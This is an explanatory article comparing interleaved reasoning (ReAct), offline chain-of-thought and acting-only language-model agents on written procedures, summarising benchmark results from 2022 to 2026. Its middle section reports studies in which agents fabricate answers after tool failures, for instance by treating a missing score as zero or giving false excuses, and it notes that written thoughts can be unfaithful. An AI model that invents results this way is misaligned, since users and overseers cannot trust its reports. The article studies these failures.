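# Interleaved reasoning and acting, offline chain-of-thought and direct action in language-model agents that follow written procedures

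## What are the three ways of running a written procedure?

A language model is a program that takes text and produces the words likely to come next. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes an action, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text for the model to continue. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a simulated house, a shopping website or a company's customer database. An observation is the text the environment returns after an action. The context is everything the model can read at a given moment, from the opening instructions to the latest observation.

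Many companies would like such agents to carry out their written procedures, which set out in prose which steps to take, in what order and under what conditions. Businesses usually call these documents standard operating procedures, or SOPs. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks built at Amazon, reproduces part of a real SOP for registering patients at a Texas health centre. Step 4 is to verify all insurance coverage three to seven days before the appointment, and step 6 is to verify insurance information before check-in. Neither step explains how to verify anything or why staff must do it twice. A clerk who has worked there for a month knows this, but an agent has only the text and what it learned in training.

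Procedures also branch. The clerk does one thing if a check fails and another if it passes, so the right next step often depends on a result that nobody has at the start. This is why it matters when an agent reasons. It can go through the steps without writing any reasoning (acting only). It can write out its reasoning for the whole procedure, step by step, before it sees any results (offline chain-of-thought). Or it can alternate between reasoning, acting and reading the results, which most people call ReAct after the 2022 paper that introduced it.

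### Actions, observations and thoughts

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give a compact formal description. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of permitted actions. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives each possible action a probability in light of the context, which is the record of everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

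For an agent with a written procedure, it is simplest to count the procedure and the case at hand as part of $o_1$.

Working out the right $a_t$ from $c_t$ can take a lot of reasoning, and this setup gives the agent nowhere to do it. Yao and colleagues show an agent that made three moves towards answering a question and then gave a wrong final answer, because the right answer required reasoning over all three moves and their results together.

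Their remedy is to enlarge the set of actions to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. The agent may now "act" by writing any text it likes. They call such an action a thought. A thought does nothing to the environment, so no observation comes back. Its only effect is to lengthen the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The model produces its next action by continuing the context, so a thought such as "the first drawer was empty, so try the desk" changes which action is likely to follow. Thoughts can split a goal into parts, pick out what matters in a long observation, keep track of progress or deal with an exception. Yao and colleagues give the example of a cook who finds no salt and settles on soy sauce and pepper.

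Interleaving does not require a thought before every action. In the question-answering tests, the agent wrote one every time. In the longer household and shopping tasks, thoughts were sparse, and their placement was left to the model.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) generalises the same idea by dividing an agent's actions into external ones, which interact with the environment, and internal ones, such as reasoning and retrieving from a memory store. ReAct's thoughts are the simplest internal actions because the running text is the only memory they change.

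### What each scheme has to go on

To compare the three methods, Yao and colleagues started with human-written example runs containing thoughts, actions and observations. They removed the thoughts to make the acting-only prompt, and removed the actions and observations to make the chain-of-thought prompt.

An acting-only agent therefore chooses $a_t$ from the full $c_t$, which contains the procedure, its past actions and every result, but no written conclusions drawn from them. If step 9 depends on something that followed from steps 2 and 5, the model has to work that out again, without writing it down, while producing the action.

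At the opposite extreme, in pure offline chain-of-thought, the model reasons from $o_1$ and receives no further observations. Yao and colleagues call this "a static black box", since the model can invent a fact early on and build on it with nothing to contradict it. The model can answer a question this way, but it cannot run a procedure that requires looking things up unless something executes its plan.

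*ReWOO* (2023) describes a system that does so. A planner writes out all the steps and tool calls in advance, with placeholders for the results (#E1 for the first call's result, #E2 for the second, and so on). Workers then make the calls and fill in the placeholders, and a solver uses the plan and the collected evidence to produce the answer. In the notation above, the model writes a plan $p$ from $o_1$ alone, and the sequence of actions follows from $p$. A result can be used as an argument in a later call, but it cannot change which call comes next unless the system also allows for branches or a new plan.

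In a looser version of chain-of-thought, the agent still receives observations as it acts, but the reasoning comes too early to use them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) moves all the thoughts in a ReAct example to the beginning, as general guidance before the actions, and treats this as the chain-of-thought version of an agent prompt. Results labeled "chain-of-thought" can therefore come from experiments that differ in whether the agent saw the results of its actions as it worked.

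Planning first is more efficient, according to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), because the model does not deliberate again at every step and independent calls can run in parallel. The survey also covers AdaPlanner, a system that revises its plan when feedback from the environment calls for it, though an agent that revised its plan after every result would be hard to tell apart from ReAct.

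A ReAct agent chooses each action from the whole record plus its own thoughts, including any it wrote after the latest result. It therefore has more context than an agent using either of the other schemes, but this does not guarantee a better choice. In the 2022 tests, ReAct scored slightly below pure chain-of-thought on one of the two question-answering datasets.

### A four-step procedure with a missing score

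The following example is invented. It shows how each scheme can go right or wrong, and it is no evidence of how often either happens. A company checks its suppliers like this:

1. Look up the supplier's financial-risk score.
2. Look up the supplier's delivery-risk score.
3. Add the two scores.
4. If the total is above 100, or if either score is missing, send the case to a human reviewer. Otherwise approve the supplier.

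For one supplier, the financial lookup returns 62, but the delivery lookup runs without an error and returns nothing. The correct outcome is to send the case to the reviewer.

The procedure, the 62 and the empty result now give an acting-only agent all the information it needs, and a capable model may well go straight to the reviewer. But the next step is an addition, and if the agent calls a calculator, it has to enter a second number. If it enters zero, the total is 62 and it approves the supplier. Someone reading the log would see a sum and an approval, but could not tell whether the agent had overlooked the missing score or taken "no score" to mean "no risk".

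With offline chain-of-thought, the handling of a missing score depends on the version. A model with no tools has no scores at all, so it can only write out the rule ("if both scores exist and come to 100 or less, approve") or make up two plausible numbers and add them. A ReWOO-style planner would assign the financial score to #E1, the delivery score to #E2 and their sum to #E3, then compare #E3 with 100. It would write this plan before anyone knew a score was missing. If the planner included the clause about missing scores, and the system can follow a branch, the case reaches the reviewer. If the planner reduced step 4 to the comparison, the calculator receives a blank. The solver may still notice, and *ReWOO* reports better results from telling the solver to use the plans and evidence "with caution". This gives some protection against a wrong answer, but less against an approval that has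 already gone out.

After the empty result, a ReAct agent can write a thought that no delivery score came back and step 4 covers missing scores, so the case goes to the reviewer and the addition no longer matters. ReAct seems designed for this kind of situation. But the agent can also write that the supplier has no delivery risk on record, so the score is 0 and the total is 62. The mistake and its justification then stay in the context, where every later step can build on them.

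Real agents make this mistake. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in the tools of four ReAct-style agents, running on two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one experiment they varied only what the faulty call returned. With reasoning switched on, the agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 19.8% of runs when the call returned a valid but empty result, 16.0% when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable, and 35.2% when it returned a misleading fragment of the data.

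Kaynar and colleagues also ran their main set of faults with the written reasoning removed, which made the agents acting-only. Fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while correct recoveries stayed almost the same (45.6% and 45.5%). Runs in which the agent reported a failure or gave no answer fell from 37.1% to about 29%. Reasoning apparently did little to help these agents find a way around a fault, but it made them less likely to fabricate an answer. The test did not cover offline chain-of-thought, because it removed the reasoning entirely instead of moving it to the start.

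The wording of the procedure may matter as much as the scheme. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway, including by treating missing data as zero or "none", or if it gave a false excuse for withholding one. Under their standard prompt, the model was dishonest 14.10% of the time across all types of failure. It was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest 8.1% of the time when the tool reported success and returned an empty result. The overall rate fell to 0.87% when they added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, with a list of what counts as failure. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a failure status to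 report, reduced the rate only to 6.54%.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the original prompt lacked a named alternative to answering. The clause "or if either score is missing" supplies one in the supplier procedure, so step 4 would probably be far more dangerous without it under any scheme. However, the model writes the status line after seeing the result and before answering, which makes the line a very short thought in ReAct's sense. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of naming the failure from the benefit of having to write something down about it.

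### Planning, execution and two ways of counting errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Agent research has often tested both at once. For example, an agent told to find a desk lamp in an unfamiliar house has to plan a search and then carry it out. If it fails, it may be unclear whether the plan or the execution went wrong.

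Sinha and colleagues isolate execution by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it is given one or more words and has to look up their values and add them to a running total. This is close to repeating the first three steps of the supplier check for as many turns as the experimenter chooses.

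A business procedure lies somewhere in between. Its author has done most of the planning, but the agent still has to match "verify insurance" to one of its tools, pick the right branch and make sense of a duplicated step. The written steps replace some of the work that thoughts do for an agent in an unfamiliar house, such as splitting the goal into parts, but the agent still has to keep its place and read the results properly. Reasoning therefore probably helps in a different way with a written procedure than with an open-ended task, and success on one is weak evidence about the other.

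Step accuracy and task success are also different measures. Step accuracy is the share of single steps carried out correctly, with each step judged from the state just before it, even if that state was wrong. Task success is the share of whole runs that end in the right result. Suppose both supplier scores exist, 62 and 45, and the agent misreads the 62 as 26. It reads the 45 correctly, adds the numbers to get 71, and approves the supplier, as it should for a total of 71. Three of the four steps are right, but the task fails because the true total was 107. Even rare errors like this add up over a long run.

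The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If the agent makes up a delivery score of 45 for the supplier whose score is missing, the total comes to 107 and the case goes to the reviewer, which is the correct outcome. A test that checks only the end result would record a success. The answer is ungrounded, meaning that it is correct but the agent did not reach it by carrying out the steps. The task accuracy that Sinha and colleagues report would not count this run as a success, because it credits only runs with no mistakes along the way.

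### Function calling and reasoning models

Agents in 2022 wrote their actions as ordinary text, which a script then parsed. Most current agents use function calling, a built-in format for invoking tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a loop in which the application sends the model a request with a list of available tools, and the model replies with a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The application, not the model, runs the code and sends back the output. The model then gives its final answer or makes another call.

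*MCP-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents in both ReAct and tool-calling modes. It describes a ReAct log as cycles of thought, action and observation that end in a final answer. The tool-calling mode has the same cycle but no place for the thought, so function calling, taken at face value, is acting only.

In practice, the label is a poor guide to how an agent runs. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) builds its ReAct agents on function calling and treats any visible planning text before the structured call as the thought. Function calling can also be partly offline, because a model may issue several calls in one turn, choosing them all before it sees any result. This is harmless for the two supplier lookups, but sending the approval in the same batch would be a mistake.

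Reasoning models are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before they answer or act. A setting can determine when they reason. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a model calculates the revenue from 150 units at 50 dollars each, then compares it with the monthly average in a database. Without interleaved thinking, the model reasons once at the start, about both the calculation and the query, then makes both calls and answers with no further reasoning. With interleaved thinking, it can reason again after each result. The tools and calls are the same in both runs, but the first is the looser version of offline chain-of-thought and the second is effectively ReAct.

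For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, Anthropic got a similar effect with a "think" tool, which only gave the model somewhere to write between tool calls. This was ReAct's language action implemented as a tool. Anthropic has since recommended built-in thinking in most cases.

It is hard to make the newest models act without reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* guide, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn thinking off, and they can reason between tool calls without any special setting. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models states that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none". Logs also don't show the full reasoning. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and its recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's reasoning tokens are also invisible to the developer, although they take up room in the context. A log that shows only calls and results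 may therefore come from a model that reasoned at length before each call, or from one that skipped the reasoning because the step looked easy.

An experiment that compares "function calling" with "ReAct" may therefore be comparing either no reasoning or hidden reasoning with visible reasoning, and readers need to know the model and its settings to tell which. PaLM-540B, the model that Yao and colleagues prompted in 2022, had no hidden reasoning of this sort, so the labels in their comparison were accurate.

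## What did the first comparison of the three find?

Yao and colleagues ran their comparison in 2022 on PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. For the main tests, they did no training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, six for one task and as few as one for another, and the model continued in the same format on a new problem. The acting-only and chain-of-thought prompts were shortened ReAct examples, so every scheme used the same example problems. PaLM-540B is long obsolete, and its scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the evidence about what kind of mistake each scheme produces is a better guide.

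### Answering questions with a search tool

Two of the four tasks were about facts in Wikipedia. HotpotQA is a set of questions, such as which of two magazines started first, that each require at least two Wikipedia passages to answer. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. In Fever, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. On both tasks the model received only the question or claim, without the relevant passages.

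Agents that could act had three actions. A search returned the first five sentences of the page with a given name, or a list of similar page names if no such page existed. A lookup returned the next sentence containing a given phrase on the page, like Ctrl+F in a browser. The third action submitted the answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately limited these actions so that the model would have to find the right page by reasoning.

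The table gives their main results in percent, including those for the two interactive tasks described further down.

| Scheme | HotpotQA (exact match) | Fever (accuracy) | ALFWorld (success, best of six prompts) | WebShop (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning or search | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Offline chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | not run | not run |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
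| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best mix of ReAct and sampled chains of thought | 35.1 | 64.6 | not run | not run |

ReAct beat direct action by about two points on each question-answering task. It beat offline chain-of-thought by 4.6 points on Fever but lost to it by 2.0 on HotpotQA. PaLM also did better on HotpotQA when it simply answered, without reasoning or searching (first row). The model had presumably learned much of Wikipedia in training, so a few sentences from a clumsy search tool added little.

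Searching helped more on Fever, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail. In one published example, the claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The chain-of-thought model accepted the date without looking it up and judged the claim supported. The acting-only agent searched for the film and found the right page, but made no use of it and gave the same wrong answer. The ReAct agent made the same search, wrote down that the film was from 2007, and refuted the claim.

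The two-point gaps on HotpotQA are too small to support strong conclusions. In a separate run on 500 random questions, PaLM-540B with ReAct scored 29.4, two points above its score in the main comparison and equal to the chain-of-thought score there. The standard error at that sample size is about two points. ReAct's Fever score with PaLM also varies, from 60.9 in the main comparison to 62.2 in the researchers' code repository, *ReAct Prompting*. It seems safest to call ReAct and chain-of-thought tied on HotpotQA and to give ReAct a modest lead on Fever.

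Combining the two schemes worked better than using either alone. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer. This voting alone scored 33.4 on HotpotQA and 60.4 on Fever. They then tried two ways of combining it with ReAct. The first ran ReAct and switched to voting if there was no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever, and it scored 35.1 on HotpotQA. The second started with voting and switched to ReAct if the leading answer had fewer than half the votes, and it scored 64.6 on Fever. Most of the gain over plain ReAct on HotpotQA came from voting, while on Fever searching added about four points to the voting score. Disagreement among the samples is apparently a rough sign that the model doesn't know something and should look it up.

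Small models also had trouble learning the ReAct format from examples in the prompt. On PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, it became the best, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. A weak result for ReAct prompting may therefore be partly due to the model not having been trained on the format.

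### Where the wrong answers came from

To see how the two schemes failed, Yao and colleagues drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each of ReAct and chain-of-thought and labelled all 200 by hand. The incorrect runs broke down like this:

| Cause of failure | Offline chain-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error, including repeated loops | 16% | 47% |
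| Search returned nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Right answer, but no precise match with the reference | 28% | 29% |

Both schemes missed a little over 70% of the questions, so their columns can be compared directly. The last row mostly reflects problems with the scoring. In one case, the model answered "Psych" and the reference answer was a whole sentence about the television series *Psych*. If the runs in that row counted as correct, both schemes would score just under 50%.

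In most of the real chain-of-thought failures, the model made up facts. For example, when asked when a journal from an organisation in the Bronx first appeared, the model wrote 1916 and had no outside information to contradict it. The reference answer was 1909.

ReAct had no failures of this sort in the sample, but it made about three times as many reasoning errors. One question names nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The agent started searching for the nine people one by one, beginning with Harvey Fierstein and Linda Hart, though the musical's page would presumably have been a better place to look. The chain-of-thought model had fewer decisions to get wrong, but it also made reasoning errors. For example, it correctly gave two basketball players' birth years as 1987 and 1961, then said the younger player was older.

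In one frequent error, which appeared only in the ReAct runs, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues counted these loops as reasoning errors, since the model had failed to work out what to do next. They suspected the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, and suggested that a method that considers several continuations might help. They did not test this, and later researchers have pointed to self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context.

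Unhelpful searches account for another 23%. In these runs the search returned nothing or lacked the needed information, and the agent then had trouble finding another approach. An offline model can't fail this way because it never searches.

Offline chain-of-thought went wrong mainly when the model lacked facts and made them up. ReAct retrieved many of those facts, and its errors came mainly from bad decisions about what to do after a lookup, whether or not the lookup returned anything. In the supplier check from the previous section, an invented risk score would be the first kind of error, and repeating the same empty lookup would be the second. Yao and colleagues did not label the failures of acting only, so there are no such figures for it.

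The 0% for hallucination comes from only about 50 failed runs with a tool that worked. The ReAct-style agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested with faulty tools fabricated answers fairly often. Some of the correct answers in 2022 were also ungrounded, 14% of them for chain-of-thought and 6% for ReAct. For example, the ReAct agent was asked whether the board game *San Marco* or the board game *About Time* came out first. It found a page about a district of Venice, found no page for *About Time*, wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film, and concluded correctly that *San Marco* came first. The 14% and 6% represent seven runs and three, which are too few to show that ReAct gives fewer ungrounded correct answers. The difference in hallucinated failures is far too large to be chance.

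### A simulated house and an online shop

The other two tasks are closer to what agents do now, because the agent has to change something in an environment. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent receives a goal, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop, and types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" or "take knife 1 from countertop 2". The six types of goal are moving an object, cleaning an object and moving it, heating one and moving it, cooling one and moving it, examining an object under a lamp, and moving two objects. A game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues tested on 134 games that were not in the training set.

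Yao and colleagues wrote three example runs for each type of goal and put two in each prompt, which made six prompts. ReAct solved 71% of the games with its best prompt, and acting only solved 45% with its best. Choosing the best of six after seeing the scores inflates both results, so ReAct's average of 57% is fairer. With its worst prompt, ReAct still solved 48%, slightly more than acting only at its best. Yao and colleagues don't give an acting-only average, but they report an average relative gain of 62% for ReAct, which implies an acting-only average of about 35%.

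The scores for each type of goal make the gap look less certain. The acting-only scores range from 41% to 88%, too high to average 45% over these games, so each score is probably the best of six prompts for that type. Weighted by the number of games of each type, the scores average about 64% for acting only and 76% for ReAct. If that reading is right, better-chosen examples would have closed more than half of the gap without any thoughts.

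In the published runs of the knife game, the acting-only agent got lost. It picked up a knife, went to a countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink from there. The game replied "Nothing happens." The agent walked to another countertop, tried to take a second knife, went back to where the first had been, tried to take that again, and then tried again to clean the knife without being at the sink. It repeated this cycle until the run ended, so ReAct agents were not the only ones that got stuck in loops. In the same game, the ReAct agent picked up the knife, wrote that it now needed to go to the sink and clean it, and did so. The acting-only agent already had all the information in that thought in its context. Writing the thought down seems to have helped the model keep track of where it was in the task.

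Yao and colleagues also tested whether any regular commentary would work as well as ReAct's thoughts. They rewrote the example thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system that fed descriptions of the situation back to a language model. The agent then restated the goal and current subgoal at nearly every step, but had no thoughts about whether a subgoal was finished, which one came next, or where an object was likely to be. The best Inner Monologue-style prompt solved 53% of the games, compared with 71% for the best ordinary ReAct prompt. The averages across prompts were 48% and 57%.

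In the knife game, this restricted agent told itself to "find a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop and then kept trying to put it there again for the rest of the run. The content of the thoughts therefore mattered, not just their presence, although the test also changed how often the agent wrote them. On the cleaning tasks, restating the goal did slightly better, with a best score of 68%, against 58%. These results don't settle whether the thoughts had to come between the actions, and later experiments have directly challenged the idea that they did.

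WebShop is an imitation shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets an instruction, such as to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under 140 dollars, and must search, open product pages, select options and buy. A run succeeds if the purchase meets every requirement, and it also gets a score for the share of requirements met. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions and the acting-only agent on 30.1%, a gap well beyond what chance would explain. Their scores were closer, at 66.6 and 62.3, so the acting-only agent often bought something nearly right. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

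One instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than 50 dollars. The acting-only agent opened the first search result, a strawberry-banana product at 85 dollars, and bought it. The ReAct agent wrote down what was wrong with each of the first three results, opened the most promising one, and selected the apple cinnamon flavour and the pack of 16. In the thought just before those clicks, however, it had approved the pack of 6. It still made the right purchase, which suggests that its thoughts may not faithfully describe how it chose.

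Yao and colleagues never ran offline chain-of-thought on the two interactive tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop. Reasoning alone can't complete these tasks, but they could have had the model write a full plan first and then act without further thoughts. The three-way comparison therefore exists only for question answering, and ReAct's large gains on ALFWorld and WebShop are gains over acting only. According to *ReAct Prompting*, replacing PaLM with GPT-3 raised ReAct's success rate from 70.9% to 78.4% on ALFWorld and lowered it from 40% to 35.8% on WebShop.

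Neither task comes with a written procedure. The agent receives a goal and one or two examples of someone reaching a similar goal, and has to work out the steps. A written procedure would already contain many of the agent's useful thoughts in ALFWorld, such as the one that splits "put a clean knife on a countertop" into finding, taking, cleaning and placing.

### ALFWorld and WebShop in 2025 and 2026

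The gap between acting only and ReAct on ALFWorld was smaller with later models. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same number of games, and it scored 76.1% with acting only and 85.1% with ReAct. They also tested something like the missing third scheme, in which the agent plans once at the first step and then acts. It scored 85.8%, about the same as ReAct.

Small models with task-specific training now score even higher. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters, and reached 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop, where human experts scored 59.6%. They list 31.2% and 19.5% for the same model with plain ReAct prompting. The trained agents still write reasoning before each action, as in ReAct.

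For larger general-purpose models, the surrounding software makes a large difference. In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team automatically tuned the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 83.6% to 94.8% on ALFWorld and from 60% to 76% on WebShop, while GPT-5.4's rose from 76.9% to 97.8% and from 55% to 73%. These figures are generous. The team counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, used only 100 WebShop tasks, and tuned on the same tasks it used for scoring.

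A score for "ReAct on ALFWorld" therefore means little without details of the setup. Qwen3.5-9B solved 53.0% of the games in *HarnessX* before any tuning, again with two attempts, but *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports 14.9% for the same model with plain ReAct and one attempt. ReAct agents also still get stuck in loops. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in a form that the game did not recognise, and repeated them so often that neither model had a usable ReAct score.

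High scores on ALFWorld may not require much reasoning. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that uses no language model. The script visits places in a fixed order, based on how often the target object appeared in each kind of place in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and once it has the object it runs a fixed sequence for that type of goal. It solved all 134 test games, in 9.7 steps on average. Chen and Chen also tested a trained agent that solved 91.8% of the games normally and 74.6% when they blanked out every observation. The agent could still solve those games because its prompt also listed the actions currently possible, which show what is in front of it.

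The example prompts from 2022 contain no such list, so PaLM could not have used that shortcut. But the script is in effect a written procedure, and ReAct's thoughts in the knife game contained much of the same information: a list of likely places, a plan to check them one by one, and what to do with the knife afterwards. So some of the gain on ALFWorld in 2022 may have come from giving the agent a sensible routine, which it could have had before its first action.

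## Is it the interleaving that helps?

If thoughts have to come between actions, an agent should do worse when they are all moved to the start. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* reported a test of this on ALFWorld, the simulated house, in 2024. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, revised the study and added WebShop, more models and an acting-only baseline.

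The experiments changed only the worked examples in the prompt, and the games stayed the same. This changed how an agent reasoned because the models copied the pattern of the examples and wrote no thoughts if the examples had none.

### Moving the thoughts and changing what they say

In an ordinary ReAct example, the thought "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it" comes just after the agent finds the bottle. For the moved version, Bhambri and colleagues put all of an example's thoughts in one block before the first action and reworded them to fit their new position, so this thought began "Once I find a spraybottle". The agent still received an observation after every action, so this setup is the looser version of chain-of-thought.

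Other versions left the thoughts where they were and changed their content. In one, a placebo such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step" replaced the useful thoughts. In another, each example included two failed actions and the game's reply, "Nothing happens." Normally both examples have the same type of goal as the test game, such as cleaning an object and moving it. The researchers also tried replacing one or both with examples of a different type.

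The table gives the percentage of games solved. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the others 60.

| Model | Acting only | ReAct | Thoughts moved to start | Placebo thoughts | Failed actions added | One example of another type | Both examples of another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
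| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50 | 16.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 53.3 | 60 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start raised the success rate of every OpenAI model, by 11 to 20 points. Claude 3 Opus did about 7 points worse, but a score near 50% over 60 games is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Acting without thoughts also beat ReAct on two of the four models tested with both, including by 43 points on the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

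Thoughts written between actions can do harm, as one published game shows. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent found the pencil, saw that shelf 1 was empty, and wrote that it therefore needed to find another shelf. It then rejected shelf 2 because there was a mug on it. After several more thoughts like these, it ran out of places to try and failed. When the agent did its thinking at the start instead, it wrote a single plan (find a pencil, take it, put it on the shelf) and succeeded.

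Kim and colleagues' later result with GPT-4o also supports this, since planning once and ReAct scored about the same. So there is fairly good evidence that on ALFWorld the thoughts don't have to come between the actions. But Bhambri and colleagues note that they could move the thoughts only because ALFWorld does not change dynamically. A plan to search the cabinets and then the drawers is as good there at step 20 as at step 1.

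Their claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters is weaker. The placebo did not lower the success rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, but it lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's by about 10 points and Claude 3 Opus's by about 27, nearly half its successes. Claude also gained the most from ReAct over acting only.

Some of the low scores may have little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o solved no games under any of the prompts because it kept adding justifications to its commands, which the game then couldn't parse. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser for one model. Kim and colleagues' GPT-4o agent solved most of the games by acting only, so the model was able to play them. GPT-4's poor ReAct score may have a similar cause. On WebShop, no model succeeded more than 8% of the time under any of these prompts, compared with 40% for PaLM in 2022, so differences between these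 scores mean little.

### Do the agents just copy their examples?

The examples had the largest effect in the study. When both examples showed a different type of goal from the task, no model solved more than 6.6% of the games. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the examples and the task, and that the agents do something close to looking up a similar case and copying it.

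The collapse alone doesn't show this. GPT-3.5-Turbo also collapsed when the thoughts were moved to the start, falling from 46.6% to 28.3% with one unlike example and to 10.4% with two. Similar examples therefore matter for both schemes and can't explain why one does better than the other. The study doesn't report acting-only scores with unlike examples, which would show whether thoughts help an agent adapt.

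The examples were also the agent's only guide to the game's commands. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tested agents on goals that involved putting an object somewhere, but gave them examples of examining an object under a lamp, which doesn't require putting anything down. These agents had to guess how to word the command. Synonyms may have caused a similar problem. When the examples used "cupboard" where the game uses "cabinet", GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, though Claude's fell only from 56.6% to 50%.

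GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 52% of the games when its examples matched the goal, but only 9% when the examples showed how to place one object and the goal was to place two. Placing two objects takes the same commands as placing one, so the model apparently failed to repeat a routine it had just read.

Current agents usually get tool descriptions and written instructions instead of complete example runs. We can't tell from the study whether interleaving helps a model that needs no examples, and the study's finding about similarity doesn't obviously apply to such a model.

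### Acting only in customer service

The benchmark tau-bench is closer to business use. The agent plays a customer-service representative for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a policy document in its prompt and tools for reading and changing a database. Another language model plays the customer and has private instructions, such as which items to return, that the agent has to find out by asking. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the customer the required facts.

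The policy consists mainly of rules and constraints for different situations. For example, in the shop the agent can cancel a whole pending order but not a single item in it. An SOP with numbered steps gives more guidance about the sequence of actions, but both require the agent to apply written conditions to facts it learns only during the run.

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, compared acting only with ReAct on both sets of tasks. The success rates, in percent, were:

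| Model | Retail, acting only | Retail, ReAct | Airline, acting only | Airline, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.5 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 22.6 | 34.0 | 40.0 |

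One airline task is worth two points, so most of these differences could be chance, but Qwen's 32-point loss on retail could not be. ReAct made little difference for the five larger commercial and open models at the top of the table. The format of the actions can matter much more. When no thoughts were required, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 60.0% of the retail tasks with function calling, but on only 16.5% when it wrote its actions as text.

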